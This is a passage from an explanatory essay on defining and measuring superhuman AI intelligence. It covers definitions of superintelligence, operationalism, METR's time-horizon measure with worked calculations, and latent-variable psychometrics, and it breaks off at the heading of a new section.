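# Can superhuman intelligence be defined and measured without a mechanistic theory of it?

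## What it means to say that AI exceeds human intelligence

Superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that performs better than people. The term covers both programs that win at a single game and hypothetical machines that would outdo humans at nearly all mental work, usually called superintelligence. Researchers have written about such machines since the 1960s. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. No accepted theory explains how intelligence works in people or machines, so it is unclear what such announcements mean and what evidence could support them.

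The claim that a chess program beats every human player is easier to check than the claim that an AI system is more intelligent than humans. The rules of chess define a win, the players agree on time limits, and anyone can count the results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the chess program Stockfish now outplays every human. Stockfish is superhuman at a task, meaning that it is better than the best humans at one specified task under stated conditions. People can agree on this without having a view about the nature of intelligence.

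The second statement also covers tasks that nobody has yet given the system, and it credits the system with an attribute that nobody observes directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct and infer it from behaviour. Chess once seemed to justify inferring the second statement from the first. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had served as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade a skill whenever a machine acquires it, in order to keep humans special. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler one is that the match showed that great skill at chess can exist without the other abilities that accompany it in a person. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation, read a contract or plan a journey, as a human chess champion can.

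A system's level of ability is therefore separate from its breadth. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general, though barely articulate.

The word "superhuman" is also relative to people, who may be a low standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards but bad compared with the best computers. They add that writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is not particularly difficult. Knowing that a machine exceeds humans at a task therefore doesn't tell us how close it comes to the best possible performance.

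### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician Irving John Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

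In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that, in "virtually all domains of interest", "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had set a more specific standard, requiring the intellect to be far cleverer than even the ablest people in nearly every field, and counting social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Wilks (2019), discussing another of Bostrom's wordings, notes that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, so without "many domains" the definition would include machines that already exist. The word "virtually" allows for domains where no machine can outperform a careful person, such as noughts and crosses, in which two careful players always draw.

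*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines "AGI" as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines "ASI", artificial superintelligence, as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in a single domain. According to the paper, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

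All of these authors count only tasks that matter to people, and Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling competence at such tasks "general". They argue that humans are good at what evolution prepared them for and mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The dispute has limited bearing on superintelligence, because Bostrom's "domains of interest" already limits the claim to things people care about, and a machine could far exceed us there whether or not either intelligence is called "general".

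### Which humans the machine exceeds

The meaning of "better than humans" depends on which humans are used for comparison. The lowest of the usual standards is the median adult, and even that depends on the sample. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting, for each mental faculty, what percentage of them a system outperforms. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that sorts AI systems into levels, compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of comparison group can completely change the result. Hardly anyone in a representative sample could translate Finnish into Korean, so a poor translation program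 would outperform nearly all of them, but it might come last among professional translators.

One in a hundred adults, or tens of millions of people worldwide, still outperforms a system at the 99th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues call a system "superhuman" only if it outperforms every human. They put Stockfish at this level and Deep Blue one level lower, despite its win over Kasparov, though they call these placements approximate.

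The next standard is the best expert in each field. Good's phrase "any man however clever" implies it, since the machine must surpass each person even at what that person does best, and Bostrom's 1998 definition states it almost outright. No individual meets this standard, because it combines the abilities of the best mathematician, the best negotiator, the best diagnostician and so on. A machine that only equalled it would still have a wider range than any person has had. Genewein and colleagues place this kind of system, which matches experts across a broad set of tasks but does not exceed them, between their AGI and their ASI.

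Humanity working together is an even harder standard. A machine could be better at physics than any living physicist and still discover less in a decade than all physicists together. Bostrom's 1998 definition did not require a machine to beat such groups. Bostrom also denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because although they can do things that no individual can, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Corporations come closest to what Bostrom later called collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom kept that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups.

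Any comparison between a machine and groups of people must specify which tools the groups may use. If they may use anything they can build, they could first build a superintelligence and then solve the task with it, so no machine would ever count as exceeding them. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting their imagined experts to the technology and culture of 2010. They also considered a test that counts a system as superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They rejected this test partly because it sets a higher standard, perhaps a much higher one, if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

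Some writers distrust comparisons between AI and human intelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that there is no "human level", because people differ so much at any one kind of mental work, and that intelligence has many dimensions.

### Defining, detecting, ranking and measuring

Someone who asks whether AI exceeds human intelligence may want a definition of superhuman intelligence, a way to detect it, a ranking of AI and humans by intelligence, or a measurement of how much intelligence each has. People often confuse these, and having one does not provide the others.

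A definition of superintelligence states what would count as one, but it may not provide a practical way to find out whether a particular system qualifies. Similarly, "the tallest person who ever lived" has a clear meaning, but nobody can find out who that was. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition has a similar problem. A test that followed it exactly would need thousands of experts for years, which they call completely impractical. Everyday use would not reveal a superintelligence either, because a system that receives only mundane tasks has no opportunity to do anything a person could not. They write that researchers can establish superhuman performance on individual problems such as chess, but that it is unclear how to assess generality.

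Ranking intelligence requires less than defining or measuring it. Chess tournament organisers, for example, rank players without defining intelligence or even talent. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the players are, and much of what people say about superintelligence is about how far it would exceed human intelligence. Statisticians distinguish scales whose numbers give only an order from those whose differences or ratios are also meaningful.

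- On an *ordinal* scale only the order is meaningful. The finishing places in a race are an example: the runner in second place may have lost by a hair or by a minute. One could replace the numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 50 and lose nothing, because any change that keeps the order keeps all the information.
- On an *interval* scale differences are meaningful too. Calendar years work this way. As much time lies between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, but the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000, because the starting point of the calendar is a convention. One may replace every value *x* by *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, and equal differences remain equal.
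- On a *ratio* scale zero means none of the quantity, and ratios are meaningful as well. Ten kilograms of flour is twice as much as five, and it is still twice as much in pounds. Only a change of unit, from *x* to *ax* with *a* positive, is harmless.

Percentiles of human performance are ordinal, so they show who performs better but not by how much. A system that rises from the 50th to the 60th percentile overtakes a tenth of the sample, as does one that rises from the 89th to the 99th, but the two may not have gained the same amount of ability. Calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person would require a ratio scale of intelligence. The definitions above also require more than a ranking, because "far surpass" (Good), "greatly exceeds" (Bostrom) and "vastly more capable" (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) all describe the size of a gap.

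One way around the difficulty is to express the gap in another quantity that already has a good scale. Genewein and colleagues do this by counting experts and years, which are both ratio quantities. Speed also has such a scale. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, observes that someone who ran at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect by a factor. Quality has no unit, although it is what most people have in mind when they speak of greater intelligence.

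### What a mechanistic theory would be

A mechanistic theory explains how a system's internal parts and processes produce its performance. For a mechanical watch, such a theory describes the spring that supplies the force, the escapement that releases it in equal steps, and the gears that carry the motion to the hands. It explains why the watch keeps time and lets a watchmaker predict what will happen if a wheel loses a tooth. The statement that the watch is accurate to five seconds a day can be true and useful without being a mechanistic theory.

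Engineers have such an account for classical chess programs, which build a tree of possible moves and replies, evaluate the positions they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best outcome. Good proposed the beginnings of one for human thought in the 1965 paper. This "subassembly theory" modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells come to act as units, and Good used it to explain how a brain might physically embody memory and meaning. Good also believed that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Yet Good defined the machine without mentioning any mechanism, treating what it is and how one might build it as separate questions.

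Burnell and colleagues name ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish and leaves aside how it does so, although the names may sound like components that an engineer could find inside a system. Two systems could have the same strengths in all ten faculties and work in entirely different ways, so the list is not a mechanistic theory.

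Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose approach Genewein and colleagues adopt as a background standard, treat intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal definition, an agent's score is its average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. This specifies exactly what counts as success without describing any parts or processes inside the agent.

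A developer has the full program of an AI system and can copy it perfectly, an advantage over biological brains that Genewein and colleagues stress. But modern systems consist largely of numbers that training has adjusted, and a complete list of those numbers does not by itself explain which processes produce a given answer.

### Four positions

Whether a claim of superhuman intelligence needs a mechanistic theory behind it is a matter on which four views compete.

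Operationalists hold that a concept means no more than the procedure used to measure it. The psychologist Edwin Boring applied this view to intelligence in 1923, when he defined it as what intelligence tests measure. For operationalists, an AI system is more intelligent than humans when it scores higher than they do on specified tests under stated conditions.

On the latent-variable view, scores on different tests correlate because an unobserved quantity, the latent variable, affects them all. Researchers can estimate this quantity from the pattern of scores and use it to compare test-takers before anyone knows what it consists of.

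Defenders of the mechanistic view reply that a test measures intelligence only if the processes that make up intelligence produce the scores. They hold that without a theory of those processes, we can say that a machine outscores people, but not that it has more of whatever the scores reflect in people.

Some researchers define intelligence mathematically as success across a range of tasks, and consider one agent more intelligent than another if it succeeds more. They need no theory of how an agent succeeds, because the definition applies to anything that acts and obtains results.

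## Operationalism: intelligence as performance on specified tests

Operationalism began with a problem in measuring high pressures. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman won the 1946 Nobel Prize for studying how materials behave under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every known gauge broke down. Bridgman had to invent new ways of measuring pressure, and had to do so again as the pressures rose.

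Einstein's theory of relativity made the same problem look more general. Einstein had noticed that physicists said two distant events happened at the same time without specifying how anyone could check. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman proposed a remedy: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". These operations are chiefly the steps someone takes to measure the thing in question.

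Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler, but they work out the distance to the moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, because the operations differ. Scientists may call both "length" if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used, but he considered this agreement only a practical reason to share a name. He also warned that because the number line has no end, people easily assume that a quantity has no end either, even where nobody has a way to measure it. Someone who says that a future machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person makes this assumption.

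### Boring and Stevens

The best-known operational definition of intelligence is older than Bridgman's book. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked intelligence tests in *The New Republic*, arguing in part that nobody had defined intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring answered in the same magazine, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this definition as a starting point, to be extended when further observation allowed, and conceded that the ordinary meaning of the word is much broader. Critics often quote his sentence as an example of circular reasoning. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* dates Boring's turn to operationism proper (psychologists' usual name for the doctrine) to between 1930 and 1934.

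Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens extended the idea to all of psychology. In two papers of 1935, he argued that psychologists should define every concept by public, repeatable operations. He promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions", since researchers who defined their terms this way would no longer misunderstand one another. The psychologist Sigmund Koch recalled that within a few years virtually everyone in the field was some kind of operationist. Stevens later introduced the distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

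Edward Tolman's experiments on rats show how an operational definition works. Tolman needed to control how hungry the animals were. Because nobody can observe a rat's feelings, he defined hunger as the time since the last feeding, which anyone can measure with a clock. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

Bridgman disliked what psychologists had made of operationalism. He thought a scientist could rely only on operations he had performed and checked himself, and by 1936 he had, in his words, "rather washed my hands" of Stevens. Stevens's public version is more useful for claims about AI, because those who make such claims and those who doubt them need results that both can check.

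### The case for measuring without a theory

Operationalists can point out that their approach works well for single tasks. Two people who disagree about whether Stockfish understands chess, or whether any machine can think, can still use its game results to judge whether it is superhuman at chess. Those results could have shown that it wasn't, and interpreting them doesn't require a theory of how Stockfish or a grandmaster chooses a move. No comparable test would settle whether Stockfish "really" understands the game.

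Operationalism also makes people state conditions they would otherwise leave vague. No one can check the claim that "AI is better than doctors at diagnosis" until whoever makes it says which doctors, which patients, and what information and how much time the AI and the doctors each get. Many disagreements about AI disappear at this stage because the people disagreeing had different conditions in mind.

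In a talk reported in *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that people can see AI models improving without a precise definition of intelligence. He compared AI systems to early aircraft. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers' flights grew from hundreds of feet to tens of miles. The brothers never had to settle what counted as real flight, or as flying well, and a precise definition would probably not have helped them. Sceptics could have objected that the machines did not really fly, since they could not stay up as long as birds or control their movements as finely, but about ten years later aircraft played a major role in the First World War.

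Vastola accepts this but thinks a working definition is still worth having, because it makes clear what people are looking for and care about. The comparison with flight is also limited, because miles and minutes were established units long before anyone flew, and it was obvious that a longer flight was an improvement. Intelligence has no such unit, and test writers decide how hard the questions are, so a rise in the score from 40% to 60% may be a large advance or a small one. Sohl-Dickstein's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AI systems are improving than to any claim about how much.

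### Objections to the strict doctrine

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that, on the most extreme form of operationalism, it makes no sense to ask whether a measurement is valid. If the concept means only the procedure, the procedure measures it correctly by definition. If a psychologist defined intelligence as the number of seconds a person can hold their breath, a stopwatch would measure intelligence perfectly, and anyone who objected would just be using a different concept.

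Operationalists can reply that the objection doesn't affect narrow claims. "Better at chess" means winning at chess, so the results don't need to measure anything else. They can also criticise how a test was carried out. If the answers were in a model's training data, the tester has not met the stated conditions. As for the breath-holding test, they can call the definition useless, since it would predict nothing about how well people learn or solve problems. But they would then be judging the test by its relation to other things that people associate with intelligence, and so giving up the claim that the test is all the word means. Psychologists of the next generation accepted this in the 1950s, when they began to discuss construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given construct.

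Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts without end, since every new thermometer would bring a new concept of temperature. Science aims at a simple, unified account of the world, and Hempel argued that scientists often have to change how they measure something as their theories improve. Under Bridgman's rule, each new AI benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) would define its own kind of intelligence, and no result on one would be evidence about any other.

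Bridgman's answer was that scientists should show that two methods measure the same thing rather than assume it, and can begin by checking that the methods agree where their ranges overlap. This is sensible advice for AI, where developers often present a score on one test as evidence of a general ability. But test builders do not treat each version of a test as defining a new concept. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, revised its set of software tasks in January, its estimate of how quickly AI systems had improved since 2024 changed from a doubling every 109 days to one every 89 days. METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" and considered it worthwhile because the new set was better. A strict operationalist could not call the new set better, because each set would define its own quantity, leaving no common quantity for the new set to measure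 better.

The broadest objection is that people mean more by a concept than any measurement of it can capture. Even if everyone agreed to define length by a standard metre, that definition would not cover all that we mean by length. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is easy to understand, although nobody could practically run the test it implies. Bridgman came to accept part of this criticism. In 1938 he wrote that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He allowed physicists to use concepts they cannot measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid body, as long as the theory as a whole eventually connects with something they can measure.

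A more moderate view survives these objections. The philosopher Uljana Feest has argued that psychologists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts". On this account, researchers use a definition to tell each other which observations count as signs of the thing under study, and can revise it as they learn more. Boring's 1923 sentence and Tolman's definition of hunger both fit this description well. Another experimenter could replace Tolman's definition with one based on the effort a rat will make to reach food.

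Psychologists in the 1950s added the idea of convergent operations, which means measuring a concept in several ways and checking whether the results agree. If rats that have gone longer without food also work harder for it and eat faster, all three measures probably reflect a single state. The agreement could still be a coincidence between unrelated quantities, and some critics, including Gillies, hold that only a theory can rule this out. Hasok Chang disagrees in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He points out that people also work with a quantity without measuring it, as when they melt iron without knowing the exact temperature, and that these practices can show whether a new measure makes sense. Similarly, people can give an AI system real work and see whether the work gets done. If systems with higher test scores did not get more of it done, this would count against the test,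 even without any theory of intelligence.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* has become an especially prominent operational measure in debates about AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI system completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers and businesspeople share the chart of these horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That suggestion is much broader than what the time horizon measures.

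*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtained the figures on the version of the test it used until May 2026. METR designed 228 tasks, most of them related to software, such as writing a specified function or training a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR paid software engineers to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, it used an expert's figure instead. METR then gave each AI system the same instructions several times and recorded how often it succeeded, regardless of how long it took.

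As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each system, an S-shaped curve that in this case falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. One can write it as

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in the outer brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is called the 50% horizon. The curve uses logarithms so that each doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty. Going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

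The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Take a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.7. For a success rate of 80%, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of these odds:

0.7 × (log₂ 27 − log₂ *t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

log₂(27/*t*) ≈ 1.98

27/*t* ≈ 3.95, so *t* ≈ 6.8 hours.

The 80% horizon is therefore about 7 hours, roughly a quarter of the 27-hour 50% horizon. With this slope, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. Someone who needed a 99% success rate could rely on the system only for tasks of about 17 minutes, if the curve holds that far from its middle. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these three figures as the length of task the system can handle.

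A system tends to succeed consistently or fail consistently at a particular task, so much of the uncertainty behind the 50% figure is about which tasks the system can do, rather than whether a given attempt will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if repeated attempts were independent and followed the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

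A long horizon also does not show that a system exceeds people. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and skilled people can finish tasks much longer than 27 hours given enough time. To show that a system is superhuman at a software task, METR would have to compare the system's results with those of the best programmers under the same conditions.

### Equal steps on the chart

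On METR's chart, a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they represent the same improvement. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI varies with the time a human needs, whereas METR's curve assumes a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that could do the 3-minute tasks could also do most of the 30-minute ones, so the first tenfold gain was much easier than the second. Their models also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did.

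They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their estimates of the systems' underlying ability, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than their own corrected horizons. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring this ability, and that its figures may be useful even if the label "time horizon" is inaccurate.

Their paper also lists questions to ask before treating a horizon as a measure of ability, including whether the tasks resemble real work and whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI systems. Human time mostly predicts difficulty for AI on METR's software tasks, but it had little connection to AI success when METR tried the method on tasks that involve understanding videos. The relation therefore depends on the set of tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will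 stay the same for tasks longer than those tested so far.

The choice of tasks can also distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data contained only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. A strict operationalist would have to accept this as a real gain in ability, because the horizon defines the ability. Most people would call it gaming, but that assumes the tasks represent a broader ability.

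### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, the best AI systems had begun to exceed the range that METR's tasks could measure, much as Bridgman's pressures had exceeded the range of the gauges. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and for most of those, METR had guessed rather than measured how long they took people. Estimates had also become more sensitive to statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

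On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new, harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled programmers METR had tested. This is the kind of direct comparison an operationalist wants, although those programmers were not necessarily the best in the world.

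According to the full title of METR's report, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that a 27-hour task takes an engineer more than three working days, and METR would need several engineers to attempt each one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. By Bridgman's standard, this changes the operation, because asking an expert how long a task would take is different from timing people who do it. The old and new horizons can share a name only if the two procedures agree on tasks where METR can use both.

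Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every system's horizon by that factor too. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster engineers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

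METR also added tasks relevant to AI research that have no checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR said that tasks which depend on judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has only a few of them, which makes it difficult to predict how quickly models will improve. These tasks are still operational, because METR specifies a procedure and reports the results. But the procedure now includes an expert's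 opinion of what is good, so rerunning a scoring program cannot settle a disagreement between experts.

Results from ordinary work differ even more from the headline figures. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models could complete with 80% success inside the companies. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher and close to the 80% horizon calculated above.

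Naam concludes that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. The gap may partly reflect how people use the models, since employees can give vaguer instructions than METR does and may keep the easiest work for themselves or for simpler tools. A strict operationalist would say that the companies and METR have measured different things, and that each figure is correct for its own procedure. That answer is consistent, but it does not help someone who wants to know how much research an AI system could take over, because neither figure shows which procedure is closer to the work they have in mind.

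## Latent variables: ability as the hidden cause of scores

Psychologists developed the latent-variable approach to study human intelligence, and researchers now apply it to AI. Under this approach, METR's results and those from OpenAI's employees are both imperfect measures of one underlying ability. Researchers can choose between them by judging how well each agrees with many other tests.

### Spearman's general factor

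In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between tests of different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Some correlations could have been negative, for example if people who spend their time on words had turned out worse at puzzles with shapes.

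Spearman explained the pattern with a single latent variable, *g* or general intelligence, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. As Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, the theory that a stable, unobservable trait gives rise to test scores dominated research for almost a century. In its simplest form, a person's score on test *j* is

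*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ.

The loading *λ*ⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *e*ⱼ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. If researchers rescale *x* and *g* to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

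The general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores, and it depends little on which tests a researcher picks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that people's positions on the factor predict their education and job performance. A strict operationalist cannot explain either finding.

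The theory also implies *local independence*, meaning that scores on different tests should be unrelated among people with the same level of the latent variable. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, but among children of exactly the same age, foot size should reveal almost nothing about vocabulary. Researchers cannot sort people by *g* in advance, as they can sort children by age, so they look for a latent variable that, once accounted for, would make the correlations between test scores disappear.

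### Item response theory

Spearman's equation deals with total scores. Item response theory applies the same idea to single questions. A widely used version gives the probability of a correct answer as

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function from METR's time-horizon curve. Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it.

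If a question has difficulty *b* = 1 and discrimination *a* = 1, a person with ability 0 answers correctly with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, a person with ability 1 with probability 0.5, and a person with ability 2 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the discrimination were 2 instead, the probabilities would be about 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, so the question would distinguish these people better.

The formula lets researchers compare people who answered different questions. Suppose Ana correctly answers half of a set of questions with difficulty 0, Ben correctly answers half of a set with difficulty 2, and *a* is 1 for every question. Their raw scores are equal, but the formula puts Ana's ability at 0 and Ben's at 2. It predicts that Ben would get 88% of Ana's questions right and that Ana would get 12% of Ben's. To know that Ben's questions are harder, researchers need some people who answered questions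 from both sets. They then estimate all abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the answers.

METR's curve has the same form, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from how long humans take to complete it, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' successes and failures.

### What the statistics assume

Many psychologists use these methods without deciding whether the latent variable exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argued that the methods make sense only if it does. If a latent variable were just a summary of the answers on a test with three questions, *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* and *b* would define one variable and *b* and *c* another, so the three could never measure the same thing. The comparison between Ana and Ben would be meaningless too.

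They also pointed out that researchers use the theory to calculate the probability that a test will rank two people wrongly, for example by placing John above Jane when Jane is more intelligent. Such a mistake is possible only if John and Jane have true positions for the test to get wrong.

For contrast, they described socioeconomic status, which researchers often calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, and nobody thinks that status was a hidden cause of the pay rise. Such an index can be useful without measuring anything beyond its ingredients. Spearman's equation runs in the opposite direction, from the latent variable to the scores, and someone who uses it is claiming that intelligence came first. (Borsboom and the same colleagues built a causal requirement of this kind into their definition of a valid test in 2004.)

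The second half of their argument is that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores, but this doesn't show that intelligence does anything inside one person. Imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but *g* is not one of the steps. Two equally intelligent people may also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he cannot remember the patterns and the other because he cannot imagine them rotated.

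Height is different, because the same quantity describes differences between people and changes in one person. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the shelf that a taller person can reach. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and Borsboom and colleagues described simulations that suggest caution. Some of the simulated people had one latent variable and others had several, but a simple model with one or two latent variables still fitted the group's scores from a single point in time excellently.

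The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that anything that causes differences in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. Borsboom (2015) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that a person's position on a latent variable is purely relative. If John's score on *g* is 1, and the population has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, his score means only that 84% of people are below him. It could fall to 0 because he changed, or because everyone else improved while he stayed the same. If everyone else died, his score would have no meaning. A latent variable therefore provides an order or at best an interval scale, never a ratio scale.

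Borsboom conceded that this reading is unsatisfying and cannot support much of what psychologists do, such as searching for genes for intelligence. Weinberger's position is more natural, but anyone who holds it must find the cause inside people. Without an account of the processes that produce the scores, the latent-variable approach can therefore support the claim that one test-taker is more able than another but cannot explain how the more able one succeeds.

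### A good fit with no common cause

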